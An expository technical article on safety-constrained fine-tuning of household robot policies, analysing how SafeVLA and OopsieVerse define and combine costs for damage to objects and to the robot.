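# Fine-tuning robot policies under safety constraints, with separate costs for damage to objects and damage to the robot

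## Robot policies, fine-tuning and safety constraints

A robot policy is a learned function that turns what a robot observes into its next action. Researchers usually judge a policy by its success rate, the share of episodes in which it completes the task. An episode is one attempt, from the instruction to completion or a time limit. If a household robot told to fetch a cup scrapes its arm along a door frame, knocks over a vase and then picks up the cup, the episode still counts as a full success.

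A robot fetching a cup might break a vase, which is external damage (harm to things around the robot), or scrape its arm, which is self-damage (harm to the robot's own hardware). Fine-tuning under safety constraints means training an existing policy further so that it still fetches the cup while the measured amount of each kind of harm stays under a limit.

Episodes like this one are common, at least in simulation. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored 24 existing policies against safety rules without changing the tasks or the tests for success. In kitchen tasks, 38 to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one rule. In tabletop tasks, the fifteen policies with success above 90% still broke a rule in 18 to 28% of their episodes. Some violations concern the surroundings, such as pushing a bystander object more than 5 mm or pressing on furniture with more than 200 newtons.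 Others concern the robot, such as loading a joint beyond 87 newton-metres or letting the arm touch itself. These figures measure carelessness more than breakage, since moving an object 5 mm is much less serious than breaking it.

Navigation has the same gap. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) found contact with obstacles in 38.5 to 56.8% of the successful episodes of six agents that follow written route instructions. They counted a contact when the simulator cut short a forward step that would have left the walkable floor, and did not measure force. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts episodes into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. These categories are useful because they distinguish a robot that fails by standing still from one that fails by crashing into furniture.

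### From imitation to trial and error

Most of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a visual encoder turns the images into lists of numbers, a large language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the command. Some VLAs also receive the robot's joint positions. The command may be one of a fixed set of moves, a vector of continuous motions, or a short sequence of future actions. The policy is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$ over the next action $a_t$, given the observations so far $o_{\le t}$ and the instruction $l$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters.

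Imitation learning usually supplies the first working version. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, developers collect demonstrations and adjust $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)\right],$$

which pushes up the probability of whatever the demonstrator did at each step. Nothing in this formula refers to consequences. A wrong turn into an empty corridor and a wrong turn into a vase incur the same loss if the policy gave the demonstrated action the same probability in both cases.

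Cloning also has the well-known weakness that a policy soon gets into situations the demonstrations don't cover. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which leads to camera views absent from the training data, where further errors are more likely. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) adds that the quality of the demonstrations limits how good the cloned policy can be. Reinforcement learning gets around both problems by letting the policy act, scoring the results, and making high-scoring actions more likely. Learning this way on a physical robot is expensive, and *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) warns of risky trial runs in tasks that need fine manipulation. Much of the work therefore happens in simulated houses, where mistakes cause no physical damage.

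Two systems from the Allen Institute for AI are the starting points for the later experiments. The base policy is SPOC (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023). It receives an instruction, such as "locate a mug and pick up that mug", and images from two cameras, one facing the direction of travel and one facing the arm. It chooses among 20 discrete actions, such as moving the base 20 cm, turning it 6 or 30 degrees, shifting the arm 2 or 10 cm, or grasping an object. It was trained in about 200,000 computer-generated houses to imitate planning programs that knew the position of every object and followed the shortest path. SPOC has a text encoder but no large language model, which Li and colleagues treat as a standard part of a VLA. It still has a VLA's inputs and outputs, and the safety work built on it classes it as one.

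SPOC was tested in houses that were not in its training data. It picked up an object already in view in 90.1% of attempts and found a named object in 55.0%. Fetching an object, which requires both, succeeded in only 14.0%.

*FLaRe* (Hu, Hendrix and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a slightly modified SPOC with reinforcement learning in simulation. The reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 for everything else. Fetch success rose to 66.9%, and object finding to 85.0%. SPOC's earlier imitation training was essential, since a comparison policy that learned fetching by reinforcement alone scored 0.0% even with a hand-designed reward. Hu and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times lower than usual for training from scratch, kept separate networks for choosing actions and predicting reward, and dropped a standard bonus for random exploration. Undoing any one of these choices reduced fetch success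 to zero.

The same experiments include an early safety result. The fine-tuned policy averaged 10.0 collisions per fetch episode. When Hu and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each collision and trained for six more hours, collisions fell to 3.1 and the success rate barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.7%. Any more elaborate method ought to be compared with this fixed penalty. However, nobody can tell beforehand how many collisions a penalty of 0.5 will leave, and a single collision count does not show whether the object or the robot was damaged more.

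### Rewards, costs and what a limit promises

The constrained approach leaves the reward alone and records harm as a separate number. At each time step $t$ the simulator issues a reward $r_t$ and one or more costs $c_{i,t}$, where $i$ labels the kind of harm. Training aims at the expected total over an episode, usually with discounting, which multiplies whatever happens at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ just below 1:

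$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad J_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_{i,t}\right].$$

FLaRe sets $\gamma$ to 0.99 and allows 600 steps for a fetch. A success at step 258, the average length of its fetch episodes, then adds about 0.07 to the return measured from the start, which favors faster policies. Discounting is harder to justify for costs, because a vase that falls at step 300 would count for about a twentieth as much as one that falls at the outset, even though the damage is the same.

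A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) combines these quantities. In the general form that *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) sets out, there can be any number of costs, each with its own limit $b_i$:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le b_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

A policy must meet all the limits before its reward matters, and a low robot cost does not make up for an object cost above its limit. The reward is still needed because a robot that never moves satisfies every limit.

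Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) brought this form to VLAs in *SafeVLA*. (*SafeVLA-Bench* comes from a different group.) The *SafeVLA* team fine-tuned SPOC and compared the result with FLaRe, which is fine-tuned on reward alone. They identified two unsafe behaviors, disregard for objects unrelated to the task and disregard for the robot's hardware, and gave each its own cost. The first cost is for displaced objects, and the second is for collisions that could harm the robot. Neither covers harm to people.

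Ideally, they wanted every episode to incur zero cost, which is stricter than the formula above. They judged that reinforcement learning could not solve this problem directly, so they limited the expected cost instead and dropped the discount in that version. This step is standard, but it weakens the requirement considerably.

Suppose each time step of contact adds 1 to the robot cost, and the mean cost per episode is limited to 1. One policy brushes the door frame for a single step in every episode. Another has no contact in 99 episodes out of 100, but in the other its arm stays jammed against the frame for 100 steps. Both have a mean cost of 1 and satisfy the constraint, though an owner would probably prefer the light brushes. The limit does restrict how often severe episodes can occur. Because costs are never negative, a mean of at most $b$ implies that at most a fraction $b/k$ of episodes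 have a cost of $k$ or more (Markov's inequality). With $b=1$, at most one episode in a hundred can have a cost of 100 or more, which is the jammed-arm policy's rate.

The two policies would be separated by a constraint from Tangri and Calliess (2026), *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, which limits the probability that an episode's total cost $C$ exceeds some level $\ell$, requiring $P(C > \ell) \le \varepsilon$. They give the destruction of a robot's components as an example of where this is useful. With $\ell = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the brushing policy satisfies the constraint and the jamming policy violates it. Rare events are hard to estimate from samples, so their method uses the mean and variance of the cost. The variance is 0 for the brushing policy and 99 for the jamming policy. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, so it rules out some acceptable policies.

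Whichever constraint is chosen, it limits only the harm that the cost function records. It also applies to the mix of houses and instructions used in training, so the harm in an unusual house can be far worse than the average. The problem statement doesn't limit damage during training either, so the robot may break a great deal while it learns, though this hardly matters in simulation.

### How PPO changes a policy

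FLaRe updates its policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Most of the formulas in constrained fine-tuning build on two parts of PPO.

One is the advantage, $A(s,a)$, which measures how much better an action turns out than the policy's average behaviour from the same state. A second network, the critic, estimates the value $V(s)$, the discounted reward still to come from state $s$. The simplest estimate of the advantage compares the critic's forecasts before and after a step:

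$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If the robot turns into the kitchen and the forecast rises from 0.40 to 0.50, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ and no reward yet, $\delta_t$ is 0.095, and turning was a good idea. In practice, the estimate $\hat A_t$ also adds the differences from later steps, with shrinking weights. Each cost can have its own critic and advantage, with $c_i$ in place of $r$. A positive cost advantage is bad, because it means the action does more harm than usual.

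The other ingredient is the probability ratio

$$\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l) \,/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l),$$

which compares the probability of the recorded action under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that collected the data. It starts at 1. PPO maximises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right],$$

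where "clip" holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. FLaRe uses $\epsilon = 0.1$. Suppose the old policy turned left with probability 0.20. If turning left had a positive advantage, the objective grows as the probability rises to 0.22 and then goes flat. If the advantage was negative, the objective grows as the probability falls to 0.18, and again goes flat. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If the probability of a bad left turn has crept up to 0.25, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, so the full loss applies and pulls the probability back down.

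PPO needs this restraint because it reuses each batch of experience for several updates, and the data become misleading as the policy changes. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 without the restraint.

PPO's clipping is unrelated to physical safety. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping removes the incentive to move the probability ratio between the new and old policies further, but does not bound the ratio itself. A policy can also learn to hit door frames through a series of small updates if hitting them saves time. For constrained training, the important part of the formula is the advantage. A method can keep the rest of PPO and use a mixture of reward and cost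 advantages, with weights (Lagrange multipliers) that change during training.

### Why two costs

Damage to a vase and damage to the robot's arm can fall on different owners, which is a reason, even without data, to limit them separately rather than set a single limit on their sum. The vase belongs to the household, while the arm may belong to a rental company or be under a manufacturer's warranty. A family might tolerate scuffed plastic on the robot but not broken crockery, and a warehouse might take the opposite view.

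The simulator also records harm to the robot far more often than harm to objects. When Zhang and colleagues measured FLaRe on their object-finding task, an average episode had a robot cost of 12.0 and an object cost of 0.34. On the fetch task the figures were 41.4 and 2.0. A limit on the sum would therefore be almost entirely a limit on robot cost. If the limit for object finding were 2.5, a policy that never bumped into anything could knock over seven times as many objects as FLaRe and still comply.

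Reward-only fine-tuning can move the robot and object costs in opposite directions. On the fetch task, SPOC with the image encoder that FLaRe uses had a robot cost of 10.7 and an object cost of 3.3. After fine-tuning, the robot cost was roughly four times as high and the object cost had fallen by two fifths. The sum of the two costs would rise, hiding the fall in object cost. The size of the rise in robot cost is uncertain, because this is a single comparison and SPOC versions with another encoder had robot costs of 29 and 38. On the object-finding task, robot cost fell slightly, from 13.2 to 12.0, while object cost rose slightly, from 0.31 to 0.34. Both costs fell on the pick-up task.

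Separate costs for damage to objects and damage to the robot require two limits instead of one. The categories also overlap, since an arm that swings into a heavy vase may damage both the vase and the robot. Whether the separation is worthwhile therefore depends a good deal on what the simulator counts as harm to each.

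## Costs for moved objects and robot collisions

The first version of *SafeVLA* (March 2025) defines separate cost functions for harm to objects and to the robot, each simple enough to calculate by hand.

For the object cost, the simulator follows a set $I$ of objects. An object in $I$ counts as disturbed in step $t$ if it moves farther than a distance $D$ or turns through an angle larger than $\Theta$. Zhang and colleagues set the cost according to the number $n_t$ of disturbed objects:

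$$c^{\text{object}}_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } n_t = 0 \\ 1 & \text{if } n_t = 1 \\ 2 & \text{if } n_t \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

For the robot cost, they use a set $K$ of objects that would damage the robot in a collision:

$$c^{\text{robot}}_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot touches anything in } K \text{ during step } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot cost of an episode is therefore the number of steps the robot spends touching something in $K$. FLaRe averaged 41.4 such steps per episode on the fetch task. Its average object cost of 2.0 is harder to interpret because each step that disturbs anything adds 1 or 2. An average episode therefore had between one and two such steps, but the number of disturbed objects could be two or more.

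### A worked episode

Suppose a robot has to fetch a mug. In step 40, its arm knocks over a vase. In step 90, the arm sweeps three cups off a shelf. From step 120 to step 149, the base drives against a wall. The robot then frees itself and picks up the mug. Assume that the wall belongs to $K$ but the vase and cups don't, and that each object comes to rest in the same step that the arm hits it.

| Steps | Event | Object cost | Robot cost |
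|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Vase tips over | 1 | 0 |
| 90 | Three cups leave the shelf | 2 | 0 |
| 120–149 | Base presses on the wall | 0 | 30 |
| All others | No harm | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 30 |

The wall collision accounts for 30 of the 33 cost points, although most owners would be more upset about the cups. The three cups add 2 points in total, and thirty cups would have added the same. If the arm had knocked over the three cups in three successive steps, they would have added 3 points, so a slow sweep incurs a higher cost than a fast one.

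These totals assume that the simulator measures each object's movement from one step to the next, which is the natural choice for a cost per step. If it compared each object with its original position instead, the fallen vase would add 1 to the total at every later step.

Counting every step of contact makes sense for training, because if only the first touch had a cost, a robot already resting against a wall would have no safety reason to back away. The count is less convincing as a measure of damage, since the first impact may do most of the harm and the next 29 steps may only scuff the paint.

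Long contacts do occur. On their project page, Zhang and colleagues describe a robot without safety training that has to pick up a bowl. It pushes a cooler along the floor, gets caught beside a bathtub and scatters billiard balls. After finding the bowl, it repeatedly extends its arm into a drawer before completing the task. The balls add at most 2 to the object cost in a single step, no matter how many roll away, while each further step against the drawer adds 1 to the robot cost if the drawer is in $K$.

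The instructions for Zhang and colleagues' code include an example of training with a single cost limit of 2.31964 for both kinds of harm together. Because the object cost is capped, a robot could clear a whole shelf with one sweep in every episode and stay within this limit, as long as it touched almost nothing else.

### What counts as harm

The object cost is based on whether an object moves, which only roughly indicates whether it breaks. The cost is 1 for every step that a cushion slides across the floor, but 0 if a glass cracks without shifting. A glass that slides 10 cm along a shelf gets the same cost as one that falls off the end.

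The robot cost has the same weakness, because a hard blow and a light touch both cost 1. Fan and colleagues point out that with a yes-or-no limit of 200 newtons, a contact of 201 newtons counts the same as an impact of 500. The robot cost is cruder because it has no force threshold. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they chose yes-or-no costs as a clear baseline because severity depends on the setting. They compare broken glassware in a laboratory with a cup dropped at home. Their method would also accept costs that vary with severity.

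Severity can be graded with the index that Fan and colleagues use, which scores the worst violation in an episode from 0 at its threshold to 1 at a more serious level. For a bystander object, the threshold is 5 mm and the serious level is 10 mm, so a 7 mm nudge scores 0.4 and any movement of 10 mm or more scores 1. The index separates a touch from a push, but it gives the same score to a cup that slides 1 cm and a cup that shatters on the floor. Telling those two apart requires a model of damage, for example one based on the force of the impact.

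A more finely graded robot cost might also help less than expected with this robot. Its actions are fixed moves that don't set speed or force. The base drives 20 cm at a time, so the robot can't edge up to a wall. It can choose small arm movements over large ones, but not how hard to press.

#### The missing thresholds

The strictness of the object cost depends on the thresholds $D$ and $\Theta$. Zhang and colleagues give no value for either in the paper, its appendices, the project page or the instructions for the code. Fan and colleagues also listed *SafeVLA*'s thresholds as unspecified when they compared safety evaluations for manipulation. The software must use some numbers, but without knowing them, a reader can't tell whether an object cost of 2.0 means two slight nudges or two falls.

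Fan and colleagues chose a 5 mm limit as a tight boundary between touching an object and pushing it. The object cost mostly records clumsiness if $D$ is about that small, but if $D$ is 20 cm, it records little besides falls and long slides, and the same average cost is much more worrying.

A large $D$ would also leave a loophole. The arm can move in steps of 2 cm, so with $D$ at 5 cm, ten steps could push a cup 20 cm along a shelf at no cost, provided it stayed upright. The cost would register only when the cup fell off the edge. A policy trained to avoid cost might learn to do this, since pushing objects slowly aside is sometimes a convenient way to reach a target.

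#### The target object

Zhang and colleagues want to prevent harm to objects unrelated to the task. If the task is to pick up a mug, the robot has to move the mug, so this description would exclude it. But their formula applies to every object in $I$, and they don't say that the target is left out of $I$.

If moving the target object counts toward the cost, every successful pick-up could incur a cost, and carrying the object would add 1 in each step that moved it farther than $D$. The constraint would then work against the task. But if the target is always exempt, a robot that knocks the requested mug to the floor while reaching for it would incur no cost. A sensible rule would exempt the target only while the robot holds it. The test results, discussed below, make it unlikely that an ordinary pick-up incurred a cost in practice.

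### The Safety-CHORES benchmark

The costs come from Safety-CHORES, a set of simulated household tasks that Zhang and colleagues built from the tasks used for SPOC. It runs in AI2-THOR, an indoor simulator where a robot can drive around, use an arm and move objects. The program ProcTHOR generated the 150,000 houses. The objects come from Objaverse, a library of 800,000 3D models, although the download described in their code instructions contains only 39,664 of them.

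The three tasks are finding a named object (Safety-ObjNav), picking up an object in view (Safety-PickUp) and fetching, which combines the two (Safety-Fetch). An episode ends in failure after 600 steps, so its robot cost can be at most 600 and its object cost at most 1,200.

As with SPOC, the robot receives a written instruction and 384 by 224 pixel images from two cameras. The benchmark's list of inputs includes no touch sensor, so a robot pressing on a wall can detect the problem only because the images stop changing after a command to move. This may partly explain why policies without safety training stay stuck for so long. In one log from Zhang and colleagues, a robot looking for a bed hits a door with the same forward command in successive steps, while a wall, a table and the door are all in view.

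The 20 actions are the ones SPOC uses. Sixteen move or turn the base, arm or gripper by fixed amounts. The other four are picking up, lowering, declaring a subtask complete and ending the episode.

The robot is tested in houses it never trained in, with one test house for every ten training houses. The final tests are fairly small, with 200 episodes for finding objects, 171 for picking them up and 172 for fetching. That is enough to measure frequent events such as contact with furniture, but an accident that happens once in 500 episodes would probably not show up.

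The houses in Safety-CHORES seem to be harder than those in older benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues ran several policies on Safety-CHORES and on two existing sets of scenes, using the same measure of harm, and found that costs were often more than twice as high on Safety-CHORES. They attribute this to features such as narrow corners and crowded surfaces. Differences in task length could also contribute, since a longer episode gives the robot more time to hit things.

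### Five categories in the revised version

Zhang and colleagues published a revised version of the paper at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. It defines harm using safety predicates, which are conditions that are either true or false. The earlier version defined harm by whether an object moved or something touched the robot.

A state-action predicate needs only a single step. It is true when the scene's state meets one condition, the robot's action meets another, and the two together are risky. For example, if the robot is in a narrow corner, moves forward and hits something, all three parts hold and the cost for that step is 1.

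A trajectory-level predicate requires a sequence of events in the right order. For example, the cameras show a table, the robot turns until the table is out of view, and then it backs into the table. Zhang and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to the last step of the sequence and 0 to the earlier steps, and they say that better ways of assigning the cost remain to be explored. The mistake may have happened several steps before the collision, which makes it hard to determine during training which earlier actions to discourage.

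The table lists the five categories with their conditions as they appear in the pseudocode. The last column is inferred from those conditions, because Zhang and colleagues don't sort the categories by what is damaged.

| Category | Predicate | Condition for a violation | Harm mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | State-action | The robot collides where little of the nearby floor is reachable | Robot |
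| Blind spots | Trajectory | The robot hits something that is out of view but was in view earlier | Robot |
| Fragile collections | Trajectory | The robot touches and disturbs objects that stand in a cluster | Objects |
| Critical points | Trajectory | An unstable object changes its position or state | Objects |
| Dangerous equipment | State-action | The robot touches and disturbs something on a list of hazards | Either, or people |

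To detect a corner, the simulator calculates the ratio of reachable to unreachable points within a certain radius of the robot. For example, 12 reachable and 30 unreachable points give a ratio of 0.4. A collision counts as a corner violation when the ratio is at or below a threshold. The written description refers to robots that get stuck or collide repeatedly, but the pseudocode requires only one collision.

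To check for critical points, the simulator gives every object a slight push (Zhang and colleagues suggest 0.2 newtons) and runs the physics for a few frames. Any object that moves far enough counts as unstable. The simulator then puts everything back and counts a violation if the robot's action disturbed any of the unstable objects. The test detects a knife balanced on the edge of a table, but also anything that rolls. That fits the bowl episode, where the billiard balls were labeled as critical points although they were in little danger of breaking.

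The fragile collections category does not test whether objects are fragile. The pseudocode groups all movable objects by position and keeps the groups that are dense and large enough, so a heap of cushions would qualify. Zhang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to sort event logs into categories. It classified one event as involving a fragile collection after the robot hit a cart while turning and disturbed a radio receiver, some paper and a webcam.

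Dangerous equipment does not fit neatly into a division between damage to objects and damage to the robot. The list of hazards includes gas, handsaws and grenades. In one video that Zhang and colleagues describe, a robot going to pick up a checkerboard runs into a pitchfork and drags it so that the tines shoot forward. The pitchfork and the robot may both be undamaged, and the obvious danger is to a person or pet nearby. The first version would have treated the pitchfork like a dragged stool. The revised version identifies the hazard, but each step of dragging it still has a cost of 1, the same as a bump in a corner.

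The revised version's pseudocode assigns no cost to some kinds of harm that had a cost in the first version. For example, a sturdy vase standing alone is not part of a cluster and does not move when nudged, so none of the five conditions holds if the robot knocks it over in plain view in an open room. Driving into a sofa in the middle of a large room also has no cost if the sofa is in view. Neither does backing into a table that has never been in view, because a blind spot requires an earlier sighting. That last rule is reasonable if the purpose is to test whether the policy uses its memory, but the robot gets the same scratch whether or not it has seen the table before.

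The total cost of the worked episode now depends heavily on circumstances. The vase adds 1 if it was unstable and 0 if it was not. The cups add 1 if three of them are enough for a cluster. The wall adds 30 in a tight corner and 0 in an open room with the wall in view. The total ranges from 0 to 32, and can be higher where categories overlap, because an unseen obstacle in a corner violates two conditions at once. Values for the radius, the corner ratio and the cluster size would remove some of this uncertainty, but Zhang and colleagues don't give them.

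To check whether the five categories miss much, they asked GPT-4 to look through unsafe behavior and suggest more categories. It proposed electrical appliances, doors, walls, fallen objects and pointless movement such as spinning on the spot. The original five already covered between 95.29% and 100% of the violations in each new category, including every collision with a wall and 96.66% of the violations involving fallen objects.

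This may not settle the worry about the vase and the sofa, because the figure for pointless movement, 95.29%, is suspiciously high. A robot spinning in free space disturbs and touches nothing, so it can't meet any of the five conditions. The overlap probably arose because GPT-4 worked mainly from accident logs, like the one about the robot and the door. If so, the check is weak evidence about harm that the original categories never recorded.

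### One total instead of two costs

The main results table of the first version has separate columns for robot cost and object cost. The revised table has a single cumulative cost, which adds up every kind of violation $i$ over all the steps $t$ of an episode:

$$C = \sum_t \sum_i c_{i,t}.$$

For the policies that can be compared, the cumulative cost equals the sum of the two old costs, up to rounding, even though one would expect new definitions to produce new measurements.

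| Policy and task | Robot cost plus object cost, first version | Cumulative cost, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| SPOC, finding an object | 13.2 + 0.31 = 13.51 | 13.504 |
| FLaRe, finding an object | 12.0 + 0.34 = 12.34 | 12.356 |
| SPOC, fetching | 10.7 + 3.3 = 14.0 | 13.97 |
| FLaRe, fetching | 41.4 + 2.0 = 43.4 | 43.364 |

Different rules would be unlikely to produce the same averages four times. The cost limit also suggests that the rules stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues explain in the revised version that they set it to 20% of the cost at which FLaRe's training settled. For finding objects, that cost was 11.5982, which gives a limit of 2.31964, the same number as in the code instructions of March 2025. So the main results most likely still use the two original costs, with the five categories added later to describe and sort the same events. If so, the gaps in the pseudocode did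 not affect training, but the weaknesses of the original costs did.

The revised table also shows that not every successful pick-up adds a cost for moving the target object. The policy trained with constraints succeeded in 92.8% of the pick-up episodes, with an average cumulative cost of 0.372. If every successful pick-up had added at least 1, the average would have been at least 0.928. Either the software leaves the target out of the cost, or grasping an object moves it less than the thresholds and the episode ends before the robot lifts it farther.

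Readers of the revised version can work out how much of the harm fell on objects only from a breakdown by category in an appendix. For FLaRe, corners account for 7.79 and blind spots for 3.73, together 11.52 of a total cost of 12.01. Fragile collections and critical points together account for 0.47, and dangerous equipment for 0.02. These sums are close to the old robot cost of 12.0 and object cost of 0.34 for finding objects, which supports the last column of the table of categories. The match can't be exact because the blind-spot category includes both collisions with walls, which harm only the robot, and collisions with things like floor lamps, which may also break.

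## Costs from simulated physical damage

Costs based on displacement and contact measure damage only roughly. A more accurate cost requires the simulator to estimate how much damage each impact causes. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) is a framework of this kind, built at the University of Texas at Austin. It gives the robot and every tracked object a health value that starts at 100 and falls towards 0 as damage accumulates.

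DamageSim, an add-on for the household simulators OmniGibson and RoboCasa, computes the health values without changing the simulators' physics. A wineglass with a health of 0 therefore stays in one piece, and the robot can go on handling it. OopsieVerse also includes OopsieBench, a set of 32 tasks, most of which can be finished quickly at the risk of damage or more carefully without it.

### From contact force to lost health

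Physics simulators represent an object as a set of rigid parts called links. A plate is a single link, a cabinet has one link for its body and another for its door, and a robot arm has many. DamageSim calculates mechanical damage to each link separately at every simulation step.

It starts with the contact forces $\mathbf f_1, \dots, \mathbf f_K$ on the link and the direction $\hat{\mathbf a}$ of the link's acceleration. It splits each force into a part along that direction and a part across it:

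$$\mathbf f_{\parallel,k} = (\mathbf f_k \cdot \hat{\mathbf a})\,\hat{\mathbf a}, \qquad \mathbf f_{\perp,k} = \mathbf f_k - \mathbf f_{\parallel,k}.$$

Then it adds up the sizes of these parts over all contact points:

$$F_\parallel = \sum_k \lVert \mathbf f_{\parallel,k} \rVert, \qquad F_\perp = \sum_k \lVert \mathbf f_{\perp,k} \rVert.$$

A large $F_\parallel$ usually means an impact, because the force is changing the link's motion, as when a dropped cup hits the floor. A large $F_\perp$ means something squeezes, stretches or presses on the link without moving it in that direction. Adding the magnitudes of the forces keeps opposite forces from canceling. If two gripper fingers lift an egg straight up and each presses on it with 10 newtons, the net sideways force is zero, but $F_\perp$ is at least 20 newtons.

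The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ combine the two sums into a single load, $\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp$. A paper cup survives a fall better than a squeeze, so its $\beta$ should be larger than its $\alpha$. Only the load above a threshold $E$ does damage, at a rate $\Lambda$:

$$d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda \max\left(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\ 0\right).$$

Brittle objects get a low threshold and a high rate, and tough ones get the reverse.

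Thermal and fluid damage follow the same pattern. Thermal damage is proportional to how many degrees an object's temperature is outside a safe range, and is zero within that range. Fluid damage is $\Lambda_{\text{fluid}} \max(c - C_{\text{fluid}}, 0)$, where $c$ is the number of simulated liquid particles touching the link and $C_{\text{fluid}}$ is the largest number that causes no damage. DamageSim computes both only in OmniGibson, which provides the necessary readings, so the task list of *OopsieBench* mentions heat and water only for that simulator.

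DamageSim subtracts all three kinds of damage from the link's health. An object's health is that of its worst link:

$$h_{\text{object}} = \min(h_{\text{link }1}, \dots, h_{\text{link }M}).$$

Setting the robot's health to that of its most damaged link makes sense, since one broken wrist can disable the whole arm. However, a robot with one link at 40 has a health of 40 whether its other links are undamaged or at 45. Once a finger has reached 0, ramming the base into a wall does not lower the robot's health further.

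### The same blow on a glass and a gripper

Suppose a gripper strikes a glass at an angle with a force of 50 newtons for one physics step, and the glass pushes back just as hard. Assume that for both of them the force has perpendicular components of 40 newtons along the acceleration and 30 newtons across it. The parameters in this table are invented.

| | Glass | Gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | 1 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 1 |
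| Load | 40 + 15 = 55 | 4 + 30 = 34 |
| Threshold $E$ | 30 | 70 |
| Load above the threshold | 25 | 0 |
| Rate $\Lambda$ | 4 | 0.2 |
| Damage | 100 | 0 |
| Health afterwards | 0 | 100 |

The glass breaks and the gripper is unharmed. A yes-or-no collision cost would record only a single contact here.

The parameters that Balaji and colleagues used are more extreme but lead to the same conclusion. Their wineglass has a threshold of 15 and a rate of 100, so a load of 15 does no damage and a load of 16 destroys it in a single step. For fragile objects, the scale from 100 to 0 therefore works almost like a yes-or-no rule with a force threshold. Intermediate values occur mostly for tougher objects.

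The robot's published parameters are $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$, $E = 70$ and $\Lambda = 0.2$. A force of 100 newtons perpendicular to the acceleration removes 6 points of health per step, so the robot's health would reach 0 after 17 steps. But a force along the acceleration has to exceed 7,000 newtons before the robot loses any health. The robot therefore loses health mainly from jamming and pressing, and hardly any from a hard knock. This is a strange choice if the first impact does much of the harm, as it may well do to a gripper or a camera mount.

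The robot is also more sensitive to water than a laptop. It loses 10 points per step for each liquid particle beyond the first 10, while the laptop loses 5 for each particle beyond the first 20.

### One sum for the robot and everything else

Since DamageSim calculates damage for each entity, it would be easy to limit harm to objects and harm to the robot separately. With $d_{k,e}(t)$ for the damage of kind $k$ (mechanical, thermal or fluid) to entity $e$ in step $t$, the two costs of an episode would be

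$$C_{\text{robot}} = \sum_t \sum_k d_{k,\text{robot}}(t), \qquad C_{\text{object}} = \sum_t \sum_{e \neq \text{robot}} \sum_k d_{k,e}(t).$$

If a robot arm swung into a heavy vase, the damage to the vase could then add to one cost and the damage to the arm to the other. This would require regrouping numbers that the simulator already has, but no new physics.

Balaji and colleagues didn't group them this way. Their reward for reinforcement learning subtracts a single weighted sum from the task reward:

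$$r = R_{\text{task}} - w\,(d_{\text{mech}} + d_{\text{therm}} + d_{\text{fluid}}).$$

The sum distinguishes between kinds of damage, but not between damage to the robot and damage to objects. An appendix also formulates the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, again with one total cost and one budget, and with discounting. None of the experiments trains a policy using this constrained formulation.

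The entities included in the sum seem to depend on the task. For shelving a cereal box, Balaji and colleagues scale the damage "across all the task objects", and their table of task objects lists a box of crackers, a bag of flour, two bottles and a wineglass. The robot isn't listed, so damage to its arm probably didn't count toward the cost for this policy. This is uncertain because the table mainly specifies what the policy's cameras pick out, and another table counts six damageable objects in the scene without naming them. The sixth could be the robot or the cereal box. The list for pouring water includes the robot, along with a laptop, a coffee cup and a water glass. The fine-tuning task of moving a cup of water is a variant of pouring, so robot damage probably counts there.

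Where damage to the robot and damage to objects both count, a single weight for the two is hard to defend. All entities share the scale from 100 to 0, so a ruined robot adds the same cost as a ruined wineglass. The wineglass could even add more. By the published parameters, the 50-newton blow does 4,000 points of damage to it, which outweighs anything likely to happen to the robot unless the software stops counting at 100. In SafeVLA's measurements, by contrast, robot costs are many times higher than object costs. In both cases, the balance between robot and object depends on scoring details that have little to do with what an owner cares about.

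### Fine-tuning with a damage penalty

Balaji and colleagues fine-tuned two existing policies with PPO. They counted an episode as a safe completion if the robot finished the task and every object's health stayed above 95.

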